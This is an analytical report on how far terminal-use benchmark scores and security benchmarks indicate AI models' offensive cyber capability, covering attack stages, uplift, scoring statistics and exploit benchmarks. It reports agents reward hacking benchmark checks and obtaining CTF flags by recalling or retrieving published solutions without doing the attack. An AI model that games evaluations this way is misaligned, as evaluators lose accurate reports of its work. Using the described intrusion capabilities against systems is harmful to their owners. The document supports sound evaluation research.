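# Terminal-use benchmarks as a signal of offensive cyber capability in AI models

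## The inference from a terminal score to hacking ability

A terminal-use benchmark measures how well an AI model gets work done on a computer by typing commands. Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to do things the owner never authorised. Hackers also do much of their work by typing commands, so when a new model scores highly on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks range from data analysis to dealing with security flaws, it is reasonable to ask whether the model has also become better at breaking into systems. The answer depends on several assumptions that usually go unstated.

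### The command line and the terminal agent

A command line lets a user operate a computer by typing commands, for example to list the files in a folder or start a web server, instead of clicking on things on the screen as most people do. The computer prints the result as text. The terminal carries text in and out, while a separate program, the shell, interprets the commands. Users can save a series of commands in a file and run it again, which makes the command line quick for repetitive or intricate work.

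A terminal agent is a language model that issues command-line instructions, reads the output and decides what to do next. The model only produces text, so software called a harness, or scaffold, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Suppose the task is to repair a website that has stopped loading. The harness sends the model a description of the problem, and the model replies with a command to display the server's recent error messages. The harness runs the command in the shell and returns the output to the model. The messages mention a missing file, so the model issues a command to look for it, and continues in this way until it judges the site repaired or uses up its allowance of text. Commands change the machine as they run, so an early mistake can still cause problems many steps later.

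*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a terminal agent more exactly. Executing commands must be its main means of progress, the output must shape its later actions, and removing the terminal must materially change the work. A model that writes a script in one go and never sees it run therefore doesn't qualify. The survey divides competence into seven skills: forming commands, interpreting feedback, managing the software environment, tracking state, checking progress, recovering from failure, and staying within permissions. An intruder needs all of these as much as an administrator does except the last, because an intruder sets out to violate permissions.

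Terminal-Bench gives practical reasons why so many agents use the terminal: text suits language models, the terminal offers fine control over a machine, and testers can easily seal it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. The terminal is also convenient for attackers, since most systems have a command line built in, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Command and Scripting Interpreter*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods. A related entry adds that the command line is the primary means by which users and administrators work with network devices. Attackers who rely on tools the target already has are said to be "living off the land". CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques*, joint government guidance from the United States' civilian cybersecurity agency, warns that administrators find it difficult to tell such activity from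 legitimate behaviour. For example, a command that lists the user accounts on a machine could belong to routine maintenance or to an intrusion, depending on its purpose and whether it was authorised, neither of which is visible in the command.

### The stages of an attack

A serious intrusion usually involves an attack chain, the sequence of stages from studying a target to reaching the attacker's goal. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) groups these stages into three broad phases. Before exploitation, the attacker gathers information about the target and looks for a way in. During initial access and execution, the attacker gains a foothold and starts running instructions there. The phase after exploitation is often the longest. The attacker may seek wider permissions, move to other machines on the network, avoid notice, and finally take the data or do the damage that motivated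 the intrusion. Some stages need no software flaw, as when an employee gives a password to a persuasive caller.

Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software or a system, and exploit development means turning that weakness into a working means of unauthorised action. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both to carry out an attack. In practice, an attacker can take either from someone else's published work.

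Saying that a model "can hack" doesn't specify whether it can find vulnerabilities, exploit them, or both, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and that its success rate at developing exploits unaided was close to zero. Its successor in these tests, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at developing exploits. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a clear advance in exploit development. The gain in discovery was harder to establish, because spending on the search for vulnerabilities also rose sharply and earlier models may have been able to find many of the same flaws.

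### Three meanings of "hacking uplift"

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Writers on AI and hacking use the word for at least three situations.

One case is a novice who can do more with a model's help. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. The result is striking, but these engineers were novices only in a narrow sense, since they knew how to program and could judge whether the output made sense. A proper test would compare what people achieve with the model to what others achieve with only ordinary resources, such as a search engine.

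An expert, by contrast, may only save time. A skilled intruder who finishes in an afternoon what used to take a week can attack more targets, but has not gained any new abilities. Published risk thresholds mostly do not cover this case. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, finds that its members' thresholds focus on help for non-experts and fully autonomous attacks, and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's highest tier, which mentions an expert actor, is an exception.

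A model could also act alone, which strictly is not uplift because the model is not assisting a person. This case matters because human attention no longer limits the number of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an autonomous system could work continuously and against many targets at once.

Evaluators sometimes measure what a model can do alone and report the result as uplift, meaning how much the model helps a human attacker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets out to quantify AI as a "force multiplier" for human attackers by letting agents work through capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks in a sandbox. These are self-contained security puzzles that the player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the safety testing of a model named Beam, also treats autonomous success on such tasks as a meaningful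 proxy for uplift. This is reasonable up to a point, since a model that can solve a problem alone could presumably help someone else solve it. But a novice may not know what to ask for, and an expert may already have tools that work as well. Only a study with human participants can settle how much either gains.

### Four links from score to harm

Anyone who takes a terminal score as a warning about attacks is relying on four claims:

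1. A high terminal score reflects general terminal skill.
2. General terminal skill brings success on security tasks.
3. Success on security tasks brings the ability to complete whole attacks.
4. The ability to complete whole attacks leads to harm.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because strong support for one does little to support the others. Even strong correlations at each step may not carry through to the end. If a score correlates at 0.7 with a skill, and the skill correlates at 0.7 with success at something else, the correlation between the score and that success can still be about zero. If both correlations are 0.9, it must be at least 0.62.

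Researchers could check whether a score reflects general skill by testing the same model on unfamiliar terminal tasks and with a different harness. If performance falls sharply, the score measured familiarity with the benchmark. Bin and colleagues judge transfer between types of terminal task to be "insufficiently established". They also cite an audit that found 16% of tasks across five terminal-agent benchmarks open to reward hacking, meaning that an agent could pass the automatic checks without doing the intended work.

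Inferring hacking ability from a terminal score requires giving the same models both terminal and security tests and checking whether those that do well on one also do well on the other. Security puzzles can require skills that a good administrator may lack, such as knowledge of cryptography or the ability to work out what a program does without its source code. An agent can also find the correct flag without ever carrying out the intended attack, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examines runs in which this happened. In one, the agent could not download the file it needed, remarked that the challenge was well known, and supplied the flag anyway. In another, it retrieved a published solution that contained the flag. Both runs were recorded as successes, so a researcher who wants to assess skill has to read the transcript as well as the score.

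CTF puzzles differ from real intrusions, which bears on the third claim. A CTF player knows that a weakness exists and what counts as winning. The Frontier Model Forum lists this explicit instruction as a limit of the format, since a real attacker works under ambiguity. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's tests took place in isolated environments and did not cover persistence (keeping a foothold over time) or operations against hardened real targets. Other formats can also leave out parts of an attack. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) tagged their own 100 test questions by stage of attack. Sixteen touched on gaining wider permissions, and none on initial access or moving between machines. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attempt a whole attack, provide better evidence, and authorised tests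 on live systems with active defenders provide better evidence still.

The outcome of an attack depends on people as well as models. Someone has to want to use the model, choose a target that matters and get past the defenders' response. Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrate this with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write fluent phishing emails, but writing the email was apparently not what held phishers back. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Another monitoring group saw attacks rise until March 2023 and then fall suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses.

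Two kinds of evidence bear directly on harm, and both are weak so far. Records of real attacks show that attackers use AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that these records rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. Risk models try to fill this gap with estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine such models, in which human experts and language models simulating experts translate scores on two security benchmarks into factors such as an attack's chance of success. The results suggest that AI systematically increases the efficacy, speed and reach of attacks. However, they depend on judgements about what a score would mean, and because the scores come from security benchmarks, a terminal score would need a further translation before the models could use it.

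### By-product or poor proxy

A model may learn to hack without being trained to. Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible because finding a flaw starts with the same careful reading of code whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, and an agent that can keep a long repair on course has much of what it needs to keep a long intrusion on course. If so, a terminal benchmark would be informative even if it contained no security tasks, because it samples the abilities from which hacking skill grows. General and security performance would also be expected to rise together, and there are signs that they do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds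 similar growth rates in the length of software and security tasks that models can complete. Still, the statement about Mythos Preview is a developer's account of its own model, and no published experiment accompanies it that varied the security content of the training and held everything else fixed. The statement also concerns discovery and exploit development, which are only parts of an attack chain.

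A sceptic can accept all of this. Lukošiūtė and Swanda divide risk into what could go wrong, how often it will, and how bad it would be. A benchmark identifies a possible misuse and gives some evidence of how reliably a model performs it. Whether attackers adopt the model depends on cost, ease of use, scale and the chance of evading defences, and the damage depends on who they are and what they want. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that security benchmarks in general do not estimate the probability of real autonomous attacks. If so, this limitation applies even more strongly to a terminal-use benchmark, since most of its tasks are not security tasks.

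Part of the disagreement is about facts, and some of those facts have changed. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, an analysis by the security-testing company Irregular with data up to November 2025, described models as good at tactics but poor at strategy. The models wrote correct commands and parsed logs, but lost track of their surroundings and did not know what to try next when an approach failed. In 2026 AISI reported that a version of Mythos Preview had completed both of its cyber ranges, though those networks had no active defenders and the model already had access when it started. The weaknesses Irregular described in long-range planning, tracking state and recovering from errors also affect ordinary terminal work. To the extent that these weaknesses held models back, progress on long terminal tasks should bring progress on intrusions, much as the by-product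 reading predicts. This reasoning does not extend to evading an alert defender, because an agent can finish a terminal benchmark without hiding.

A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks hacking ability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls strong CTF performance "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of real offensive uplift. By that standard a low score would seem to rule out uplift, but the same report expects that a stronger harness would raise Beam's scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a test can count an agent as having failed at a point where a human working with it would easily have stepped in.

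## What Terminal-Bench tests and how it is scored

A terminal score usually comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks that each end in an automatic check. Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the first release in May 2025, with 80 tasks, and several versions have followed. A score means little without the version number, because the same model can pass more than four fifths of the tasks in one version and only a third in the next.

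### One task from start to finish

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts of a task. An instruction in ordinary language states the goal. A container, a sandbox that behaves like a small separate computer, holds the files and programs the agent needs. A reference solution shows that the task is possible, and a set of tests checks whether the agent achieved the goal.

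One easy task in the first release gave the agent an unfamiliar encryption program and its manual. The agent looked up how the program worked, used it as instructed, and passed. The Terminal-Bench team also described two failures. In one, the agent had to build the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, from source code. It opened an interactive text editor, couldn't operate it properly, and gave up instead of starting over with another tool. In the other, the agent had to locate two peaks in a spectrum of light. The file used a unit the agent didn't expect, so it looked in the wrong places and produced impossible results, including peaks of negative height. It announced a sanity check but still missed the problem. The agents had trouble noticing an error or recovering from one, so knowing more commands would not have helped much in either case.

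Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's reference harness, gives the model a terminal as its only tool. At each step the model replies with an analysis, a plan, the keystrokes to send, and a statement of whether the task is finished. The team kept the original Terminus simple so that it would not favour one company's model over another's.

The tests check only the outcome, so any method that produces the right result counts. An agent that completes most of a task scores the same as one that never starts. Since version 3.0, the tests have run in a separate container. The harness copies the agent's output files there when the attempt ends. The Terminal-Bench team made this change to block many forms of reward hacking. It also lets them regrade old attempts after correcting a test.

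### From attempts to a resolution rate

A Terminal-Bench leaderboard score is the percentage of tasks an agent solves, generally averaged over several runs. In the version 3.0 results, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra attempted each of 74 tasks five times and succeeded in 77 of the 370 attempts, for a score of 20.8%.

An agent could reach that average by solving the same 15 tasks every time and never solving the rest, or by solving every task about once in five tries, and the resolution rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two. The second pattern would be far more useful to an attacker who can retry easily and recognise success, because five independent tries, each with a 20% chance of success, produce at least one success about two-thirds of the time.

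The score also depends on both the model and the harness. The official Terminal-Bench board for version 2.1 lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4% with OpenAI's own harness and 78.2% with Terminus 2. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), GPT-5.5 with Terminus 2 solved 21 of 36 tasks from version 2.0, or 58%. The small subset, the unrepaired tasks and the model's settings could each explain part of the difference.

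### How the versions differ

Version 2.0 appeared in November 2025 with 89 harder tasks. Snorkel AI, which supplied some of them, reports that nearly 100 developers contributed (*Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 2025). In May 2026 the team released version 2.1, which fixed faults in 28 of the tasks. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine tasks relied on outside software that had changed since release, and eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, including one that required a query for one database system while its tests checked for output from another.

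These repairs raised scores a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness gained 12.1 percentage points, although the model had not changed. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, compared 19 agents before and after the repairs and found nearly the same ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. But anyone who compares an old model's score on 2.0 with a new model's score on 2.1 could mistake the effect of the repairs for progress in AI.

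Version 3.0, released in July 2026, was a new and much harder set of 74 tasks in seven domains. In its call for contributions, the Terminal-Bench team had aimed for 100 tasks, of which the best models would solve at most 30% at release. The best model solved about 34%. Scores on this version are low largely because the team sought tasks that current models fail.

Version 4.0, a trimmed and repaired version of 3.0, followed in August with 66 tasks. The Terminal-Bench team changes the first digit when testers must rerun their agents to get comparable scores, and the second when they only need to regrade existing attempts. For 4.0, the team removed eight tasks: two that all the latest models solved five times out of five, two affected by refusals, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It also fixed 19 others and gave every task an eight-hour time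 limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

The table shows how these changes affected six models' scores. The figures for 2.1 and 3.0 come from the Terminal-Bench team, and those for 4.0 come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
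| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

The harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0 separated Fable 5 from Opus 4.8 more clearly than the easier tasks in version 2.1 did. Fable 5 led by 4.9 points on 2.1 and by 12.7 points on 3.0. Some of that increase is because scores tend to bunch together near the top of a scale, but the gap also grew when measured by odds (successes divided by failures). Fable 5's odds were 1.4 times those of Opus 4.8 on 2.1 and 1.9 times on 3.0.

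By the autumn, version 2.1 was close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for a test to separate them. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.8%, both with Terminus 2. The gap was much wider on version 4.0, where Snorkel AI lists them at 64.8% and 37.3%, each in its developer's own harness.

The newest scores on 4.0 are slightly higher. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks but updates the tests. Snorkel AI ranks Copilot Fusion first on that version at 71.2%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 tied at 65.8%.

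Progress is easiest to see within a single version. Among the models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 4.0, the best one released by the end of June 2026 was Fable 5, at 44.5%, and the best one released by the end of September was Opus 5.5, 20 points higher. The resolution rate leaves out cost, which would matter to an attacker with a limited budget. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2%, but a full run cost about $3,300 with Astra and $600 with Sol.

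### Run-to-run error and sampling error

Leaderboards usually attach a margin of error to each score. Snorkel AI's margin for Opus 5.5 on version 4.0 is ±3.1 points, which reflects only how much the score might change if the same agent tried the same 66 tasks again. A forecast about hacking depends on how the agent would do on hard terminal tasks in general, and 66 tasks are a small sample of those.

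Suppose that the 74 tasks in version 3.0 were a random sample from a much larger population of tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between the result from a sample and the true value. For a score of 34% it is

√(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 74) ≈ 0.055,

or 5.5 percentage points. A 95% range would run from roughly 23% to 45%.

This formula assumes one attempt per task. With five attempts the error is somewhat smaller, and how much smaller depends on two sources of variance. A single attempt at a randomly chosen task has a total variance of 0.34 × 0.66, or about 0.224. Part of this, V, arises because the agent finds some tasks harder than others. The rest, W, arises because the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails the same task.

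Rerunning the benchmark averages out W, the variance between attempts at the same task, but does not reduce V, the variance between tasks. The run-to-run error over 370 attempts is √(W ÷ 370), which could not exceed 2.5 points even if W made up the whole variance. The task-sampling error is √((V + W ÷ 5) ÷ 74). If V were 0.15 and W 0.074, for example, the run-to-run error would be 1.4 points and the task-sampling error 4.7 points. Thousands of further runs would only lower the task-sampling error to 4.5 points. To reduce it further, the team would have to add tasks.

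If the two models' results were independent, Fable 5's 12.7-point lead on version 3.0 would have a standard error of about 7.3 points, and its 4.9-point lead on version 2.1 would have a standard error of about 5.8 points, so neither lead would be secure. But both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard sample would lower both scores, and its effect on the difference would partly cancel out. Comparing the models task by task would probably give smaller standard errors.

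The tasks are not really a random sample either, because volunteers propose them and reviewers keep those that are hard for current models. The true uncertainty about performance on terminal work in general is therefore larger than the formula suggests. Snorkel AI notes that a task no agent solves may be unfair rather than difficult, and that the results don't show which. Before accepting a task, the team therefore has experts review it and tests it with a strong agent, the reference solution and an agent that tries to cheat.

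### Security tasks and transferable skills

Few of the tasks are about security. Snorkel AI counts 8 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (9%) as security tasks, compared with 26 in software engineering, 9 in system administration and 5 in debugging. Version 2.1 has the same 89 tasks. The team's release notes for 1.0, 3.0 and 4.0 don't give a count of security tasks. Artificial Analysis lists security as one of seven fields in version 4.0, alongside software, machine learning, science, operations, hardware and media.

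A model could fail all eight security tasks in version 2.1 and still score 91%, close to the highest score recorded in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, 91.4%. A separate score on those eight tasks would be too imprecise to settle much, because its standard error would be about 18 percentage points for a model that solved half of them.

Pi and colleagues generated training tasks in the Terminal-Bench format, which give some idea of the skills involved. Their security tasks emphasised cryptography and access control, and their list of underlying skills also includes authentication and vulnerability analysis.

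The other tasks test general skills that hacking ability may build on. Agents must compile software, configure systems and debug broken environments, often over many dependent steps. When the benchmark began, its makers found that agents struggled to chain actions together, reason over long stretches of text and work independently. Version 3.0 added longer tasks and networks of several containers. Some of its tasks require agents to recover a specification by reverse engineering, which means working out how a program behaves without its original design. Others require them to produce a musical score or design a mechanical part, which has little obvious connection to breaking into a computer.

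### Transfer to everyday terminal work

Training on terminal tasks can raise a score quickly. Pi and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on maths and coding problems recast as terminal tasks, and on newly generated terminal tasks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4% to 27.4%, slightly above the 23.9% of a coding model with 480 billion parameters. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with this style of task, which a test built from different material could reveal.

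Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TerminalWorld* that experts who write benchmark tasks favour adversarial puzzles to make them difficult, and so drift away from what people actually do in a terminal. They built their benchmark from real terminal sessions, starting with 80,870 recordings that developers had shared publicly. A language model inferred the goal of each suitable recording, and an agent rebuilt the software environment and wrote tests. The researchers kept a task only if the reference solution passed, doing nothing failed, and incomplete solutions failed at least one test. This left 1,530 tasks, of which they checked 200 by hand.

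They then ran eight models on those 200 tasks with Terminus 2. Scores ranged from 49.0% to 62.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest. The correlation between these scores and the models' official Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores was only 0.20. GPT-5.5 had beaten Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench, nearly 83% to 66.7%, but trailed it on these tasks, 53.5% to 57.5%. In 55.3% of the failed attempts, the agent never tried a specialised tool that the reference solution used. One agent spent 56 steps trying to build a document file piece by piece, although the container already had programs for creating such files.

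The correlation of 0.20 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only eight models. Its 95% interval is roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong. Chu and colleagues also took the Terminal-Bench scores from official reports, and differences in harness or settings could have obscured the relationship. The recordings are also somewhat unusual, since the researchers say most are planned demonstrations rather than messy debugging sessions.

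A bias towards adversarial puzzles might even be useful for a forecast about hacking, because CTF tasks are adversarial puzzles too. TerminalWorld has its own limits for this purpose, since Chu and colleagues removed recordings with malicious or destructive commands. The tools missing from Terminal-Bench are a more serious problem. Of the 1,280 distinct commands in TerminalWorld's reference solutions, 91% do not appear in Terminal-Bench, including tools for managing cloud services and large groups of containers. An intruder inside a company's network could well need such tools, and a high Terminal-Bench score is little evidence that a model can use them.

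## Terminal agents on isolated security tasks

Terminal-Bench has few security tasks, so testers who want to measure hacking ability use benchmarks made up entirely of such tasks. In each task, the agent gets one target in a sandbox and one goal. These benchmarks measure quite different things, depending on whether the agent is given a weakness or must find one, and whether it only has to prove the weakness exists or must produce a working attack.

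### Capture-the-flag puzzles

*Cybench* was the standard CTF test for several years. Zhang, Perry and colleagues built it from 40 challenges from four professional competitions. The agent receives a short description, some files and sometimes a server to attack, and succeeds if it submits the correct flag. They measured difficulty by the time the fastest human team had needed in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

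Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 challenges. Without guidance, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The researchers also broke each challenge into short questions leading up to the flag. With these questions to guide it, OpenAI's o1-preview could often do individual steps of an attack without completing it. It earned 46.8% of the credit for the questions but found the flag in only 10% of challenges.

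Cybench is now mainly of historical interest, because Claude Mythos Preview reached 100% on it in single attempts. Newer sets also saturate quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a set of 63 public CTF challenges, chosen because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them even with large amounts of compute. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, scored 96.7%. Some improvement was likely anyway, since a set chosen for one model's failures will include challenges where that model was just unlucky, but luck can't account for a score that high.

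### Known flaws in real software

CTF authors plant the weaknesses in their puzzles. Other benchmarks use flaws that researchers found in real programs and that developers have since repaired.

CVE-Bench has 40 tasks based on flaws in web applications, such as online shops and content-management systems. Its name comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known flaws. The agent has to find and exploit the flaw in a sandboxed copy of the application. OpenAI ran 34 of the tasks three times each, and gave the agent only a general description of its goal and no source code, so it had to probe the application from outside. The company's security experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward. OpenAI uses the test mainly to measure consistency, because a tool that works the first time gives defenders fewer failed attempts to notice.

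CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). In its main version, the agent receives a description of an old flaw and the unrepaired code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw in that code but not in the repaired program.

SEC-Bench Pro gives the agent less help. It covers 183 flaws in JavaScript engines, the parts of a web browser that run code from web pages. The agent gets the old source code, the names of the relevant files and the broad type of flaw, but no detailed description of the flaw. Testers run the agent's input on the vulnerable version, a repaired version and the latest version to rule out unrelated crashes, and a language model judges the result.

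In CyberGym and SEC-Bench Pro, an agent succeeds when it makes the program fail in the expected way. This is useful to a defender because it confirms that the flaw is real. An attacker usually needs more, because crashing a program does not by itself give the attacker control of it.

### Working exploits

ExploitGym tests whether an agent can turn a software crash into control of the software. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, led its development, and some of the same researchers had built CyberGym. Each of its 869 tasks gives the agent a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must use these to write an exploit that runs unauthorised code on a separate target. Of the tasks, 502 involve ordinary programs, 186 involve the Linux kernel and 181 involve V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser.

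To pass, the agent must retrieve a newly generated flag from outside the area it is allowed to access, and a second AI agent must confirm that the first agent used the intended flaw. Partial progress receives no credit.

ExploitBench gives partial credit. It uses 41 flaws in V8, and for each one the grader checks for 16 capabilities, which range from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The agent makes five attempts at each flaw. Its score for a flaw is the fraction of the 16 capabilities it showed in at least one attempt, and its overall score is the average over the 41 flaws.

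If one attempt demonstrates eight of the 16 capabilities and another demonstrates six, four of which are the same, the agent is credited with ten and scores 62.5% for that flaw, although neither attempt demonstrated more than half. Agents that pose very different levels of danger can also get the same overall score. One agent could score 75% by fully exploiting three-quarters of the flaws and making no progress on the rest, while another could do so by demonstrating 12 of the 16 capabilities on every flaw without ever completing an exploit.

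### Ordinary coding agents against purpose-built systems

The most direct evidence on whether general terminal skill carries over to hacking comes from penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Researchers have built elaborate harnesses to automate this work. MAPTA divides it among a coordinator, agents that carry out the attack, and a component that validates the result. PentestGPT V2 has 38 tools, a memory, and a method for choosing between lines of attack. Researchers report high scores for both, but it is hard to tell how much of the performance is due to the harness and how much to the model.

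*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested three ordinary coding agents on the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 web applications with planted weaknesses and hidden flags. The agents, OpenCode, Pi and OpenAI's Codex, all ran on GPT-5 with a spending limit of $0.75 per challenge and no security-specific instructions. The researchers planted a new random flag for every run, so a memorised flag would not help. Each agent went through the whole benchmark twice.

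| Agent | Solved, first pass | Solved, second pass | Solved in both | Solved at least once | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 59 | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 44 | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 39 | 65 | $12.00 |

Codex, an agent designed for ordinary programming, averaged 67.3%. MAPTA, a specialised system, has a published score of 76.9% (80 challenges) with GPT-5, so Codex solved seven challenges for every eight that MAPTA solved. With the newer GPT-5.2, Codex averaged 79.8%, compared with a reported 85.0% for PentestGPT V2. The choice of ordinary agent made more difference than specialisation. Codex scored about 14 points higher than OpenCode and about 17 higher than Pi, while MAPTA scored 9.6 points higher than Codex.

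Even those leads for the specialised systems are uncertain. If the results were independent, the standard error would be about 5.8 points for MAPTA's lead and about 4.9 points for PentestGPT V2's 5.2-point lead.

The specialised harness, MAPTA, may do more to reduce costs than to solve challenges that Codex cannot. Over two passes, Codex solved 81 challenges at least once, one more than MAPTA, but the two passes cost about $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA's run. Failed attempts account for much of the expense. With GPT-5, Codex spent an average of $0.15 on each challenge it solved and $0.51 on each one it didn't, so a harness could save a lot by stopping unpromising attempts early.

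Dhakal and colleagues also gave Codex security-specific instructions. In two passes with each set, it solved 64 and 58 challenges with a detailed set and 60 and 68 with a broader one, fewer than with the default. Both sets also cost more to run. With so few passes, this is weak evidence that such instructions hurt performance, but it gives no sign that Codex needed them.

A better model helped far more. Codex's score rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 92.3% with GPT-5.5, which solved 99 of the 104 challenges at least once. The spending limit also rose, from $0.75 to $5, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for $0.75 or less each.

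These results are good evidence that an agent can do well on security tasks without a security-specific harness, but weaker evidence that general terminal skill is enough. GPT-5 presumably learned a lot about security in training, and the experiment didn't include a version of the model without that knowledge. The agents also ran on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with professional security tools. Web attacks may also suit coding agents unusually well, because much of the work is writing a script, reading the website's response and revising the script. Attacks on compiled programs may depend more on specialist knowledge.

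The comparison with MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 is also limited because Dhakal and colleagues took the scores from the systems' own papers instead of rerunning them. About 40 of the challenges needed repairs before they would work, so the systems did not face quite the same test. The challenges are public, so a model may have memorised how to solve one even when the flag is new. Using only OpenAI models may also have favoured OpenAI's own agent.

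### How agents obtained their flags

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* also estimates how often a correct flag reflects a real attack, using six models and 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench. The agents could spend up to $3 per attempt and recovered 1,056 flags in all.

The researchers then had two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately examine the record of every run. The models looked for the first step that really exploited the target and the point where the flag first appeared. If the target revealed the flag after a real exploit, the run counted as an executed attack.

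By that standard, 72.9% of the flags came from executed attacks. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag in its reasoning, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, mostly because of flaws in the challenges. The agent came across an exposed flag in 151 cases and remembered the flag or looked it up in 17.

Robust CBC, the hardest task in Cybench, took the fastest human team almost 25 hours. In a challenge with that name, apparently the same one, the flag was exposed, and all six models recovered it without carrying out the intended attack. Judging the models by human solving time would have credited them with a day of expert work that they had not done.

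The unsupported share varied more between benchmarks than between models. It was 8.6% on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench. Counting only executed attacks lowered each model's score by 17 to 23 points, and the new ranking correlated at 0.60 with the old one. Six models are too few for a precise correlation, but the result is a reason to distrust small leads on CTF leaderboards.

Finding a flag that a challenge's author left in view is weak evidence that an agent could find something useful on a company's network, because the flag is an artificial target. The agent arguably still deserves some credit, since real intruders often exploit carelessness.

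The figure of 17 probably understates the role of memory, because a model that remembers a published solution and carries it out against the target gets credit for executing an attack. The same paper cites CTFusion, a study in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a reused public set but 6.3% in live competitions, though the live challenges may have been harder.

The judges' verdicts seem fairly reliable. Security researchers reviewed a sample of 92 runs without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of a genuine solve and 86.7% of the verdicts that the target had revealed a flag without a demonstrated exploit. Faulty test environments are harder to correct for. In some Cybench runs the agent could not connect to its target, which may help explain why the median model recovered only 36% of Cybench flags.

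There is also no easy shortcut for checking other results this way. A simple keyword search of the command that produced the flag marked 28.2% of executed attacks and 29.0% of unsupported flags as suspicious, so it could not distinguish the two. Dhakal and colleagues use new random flags, which rule out a memorised answer, but their scoring would still accept a flag that a challenge exposed by mistake.

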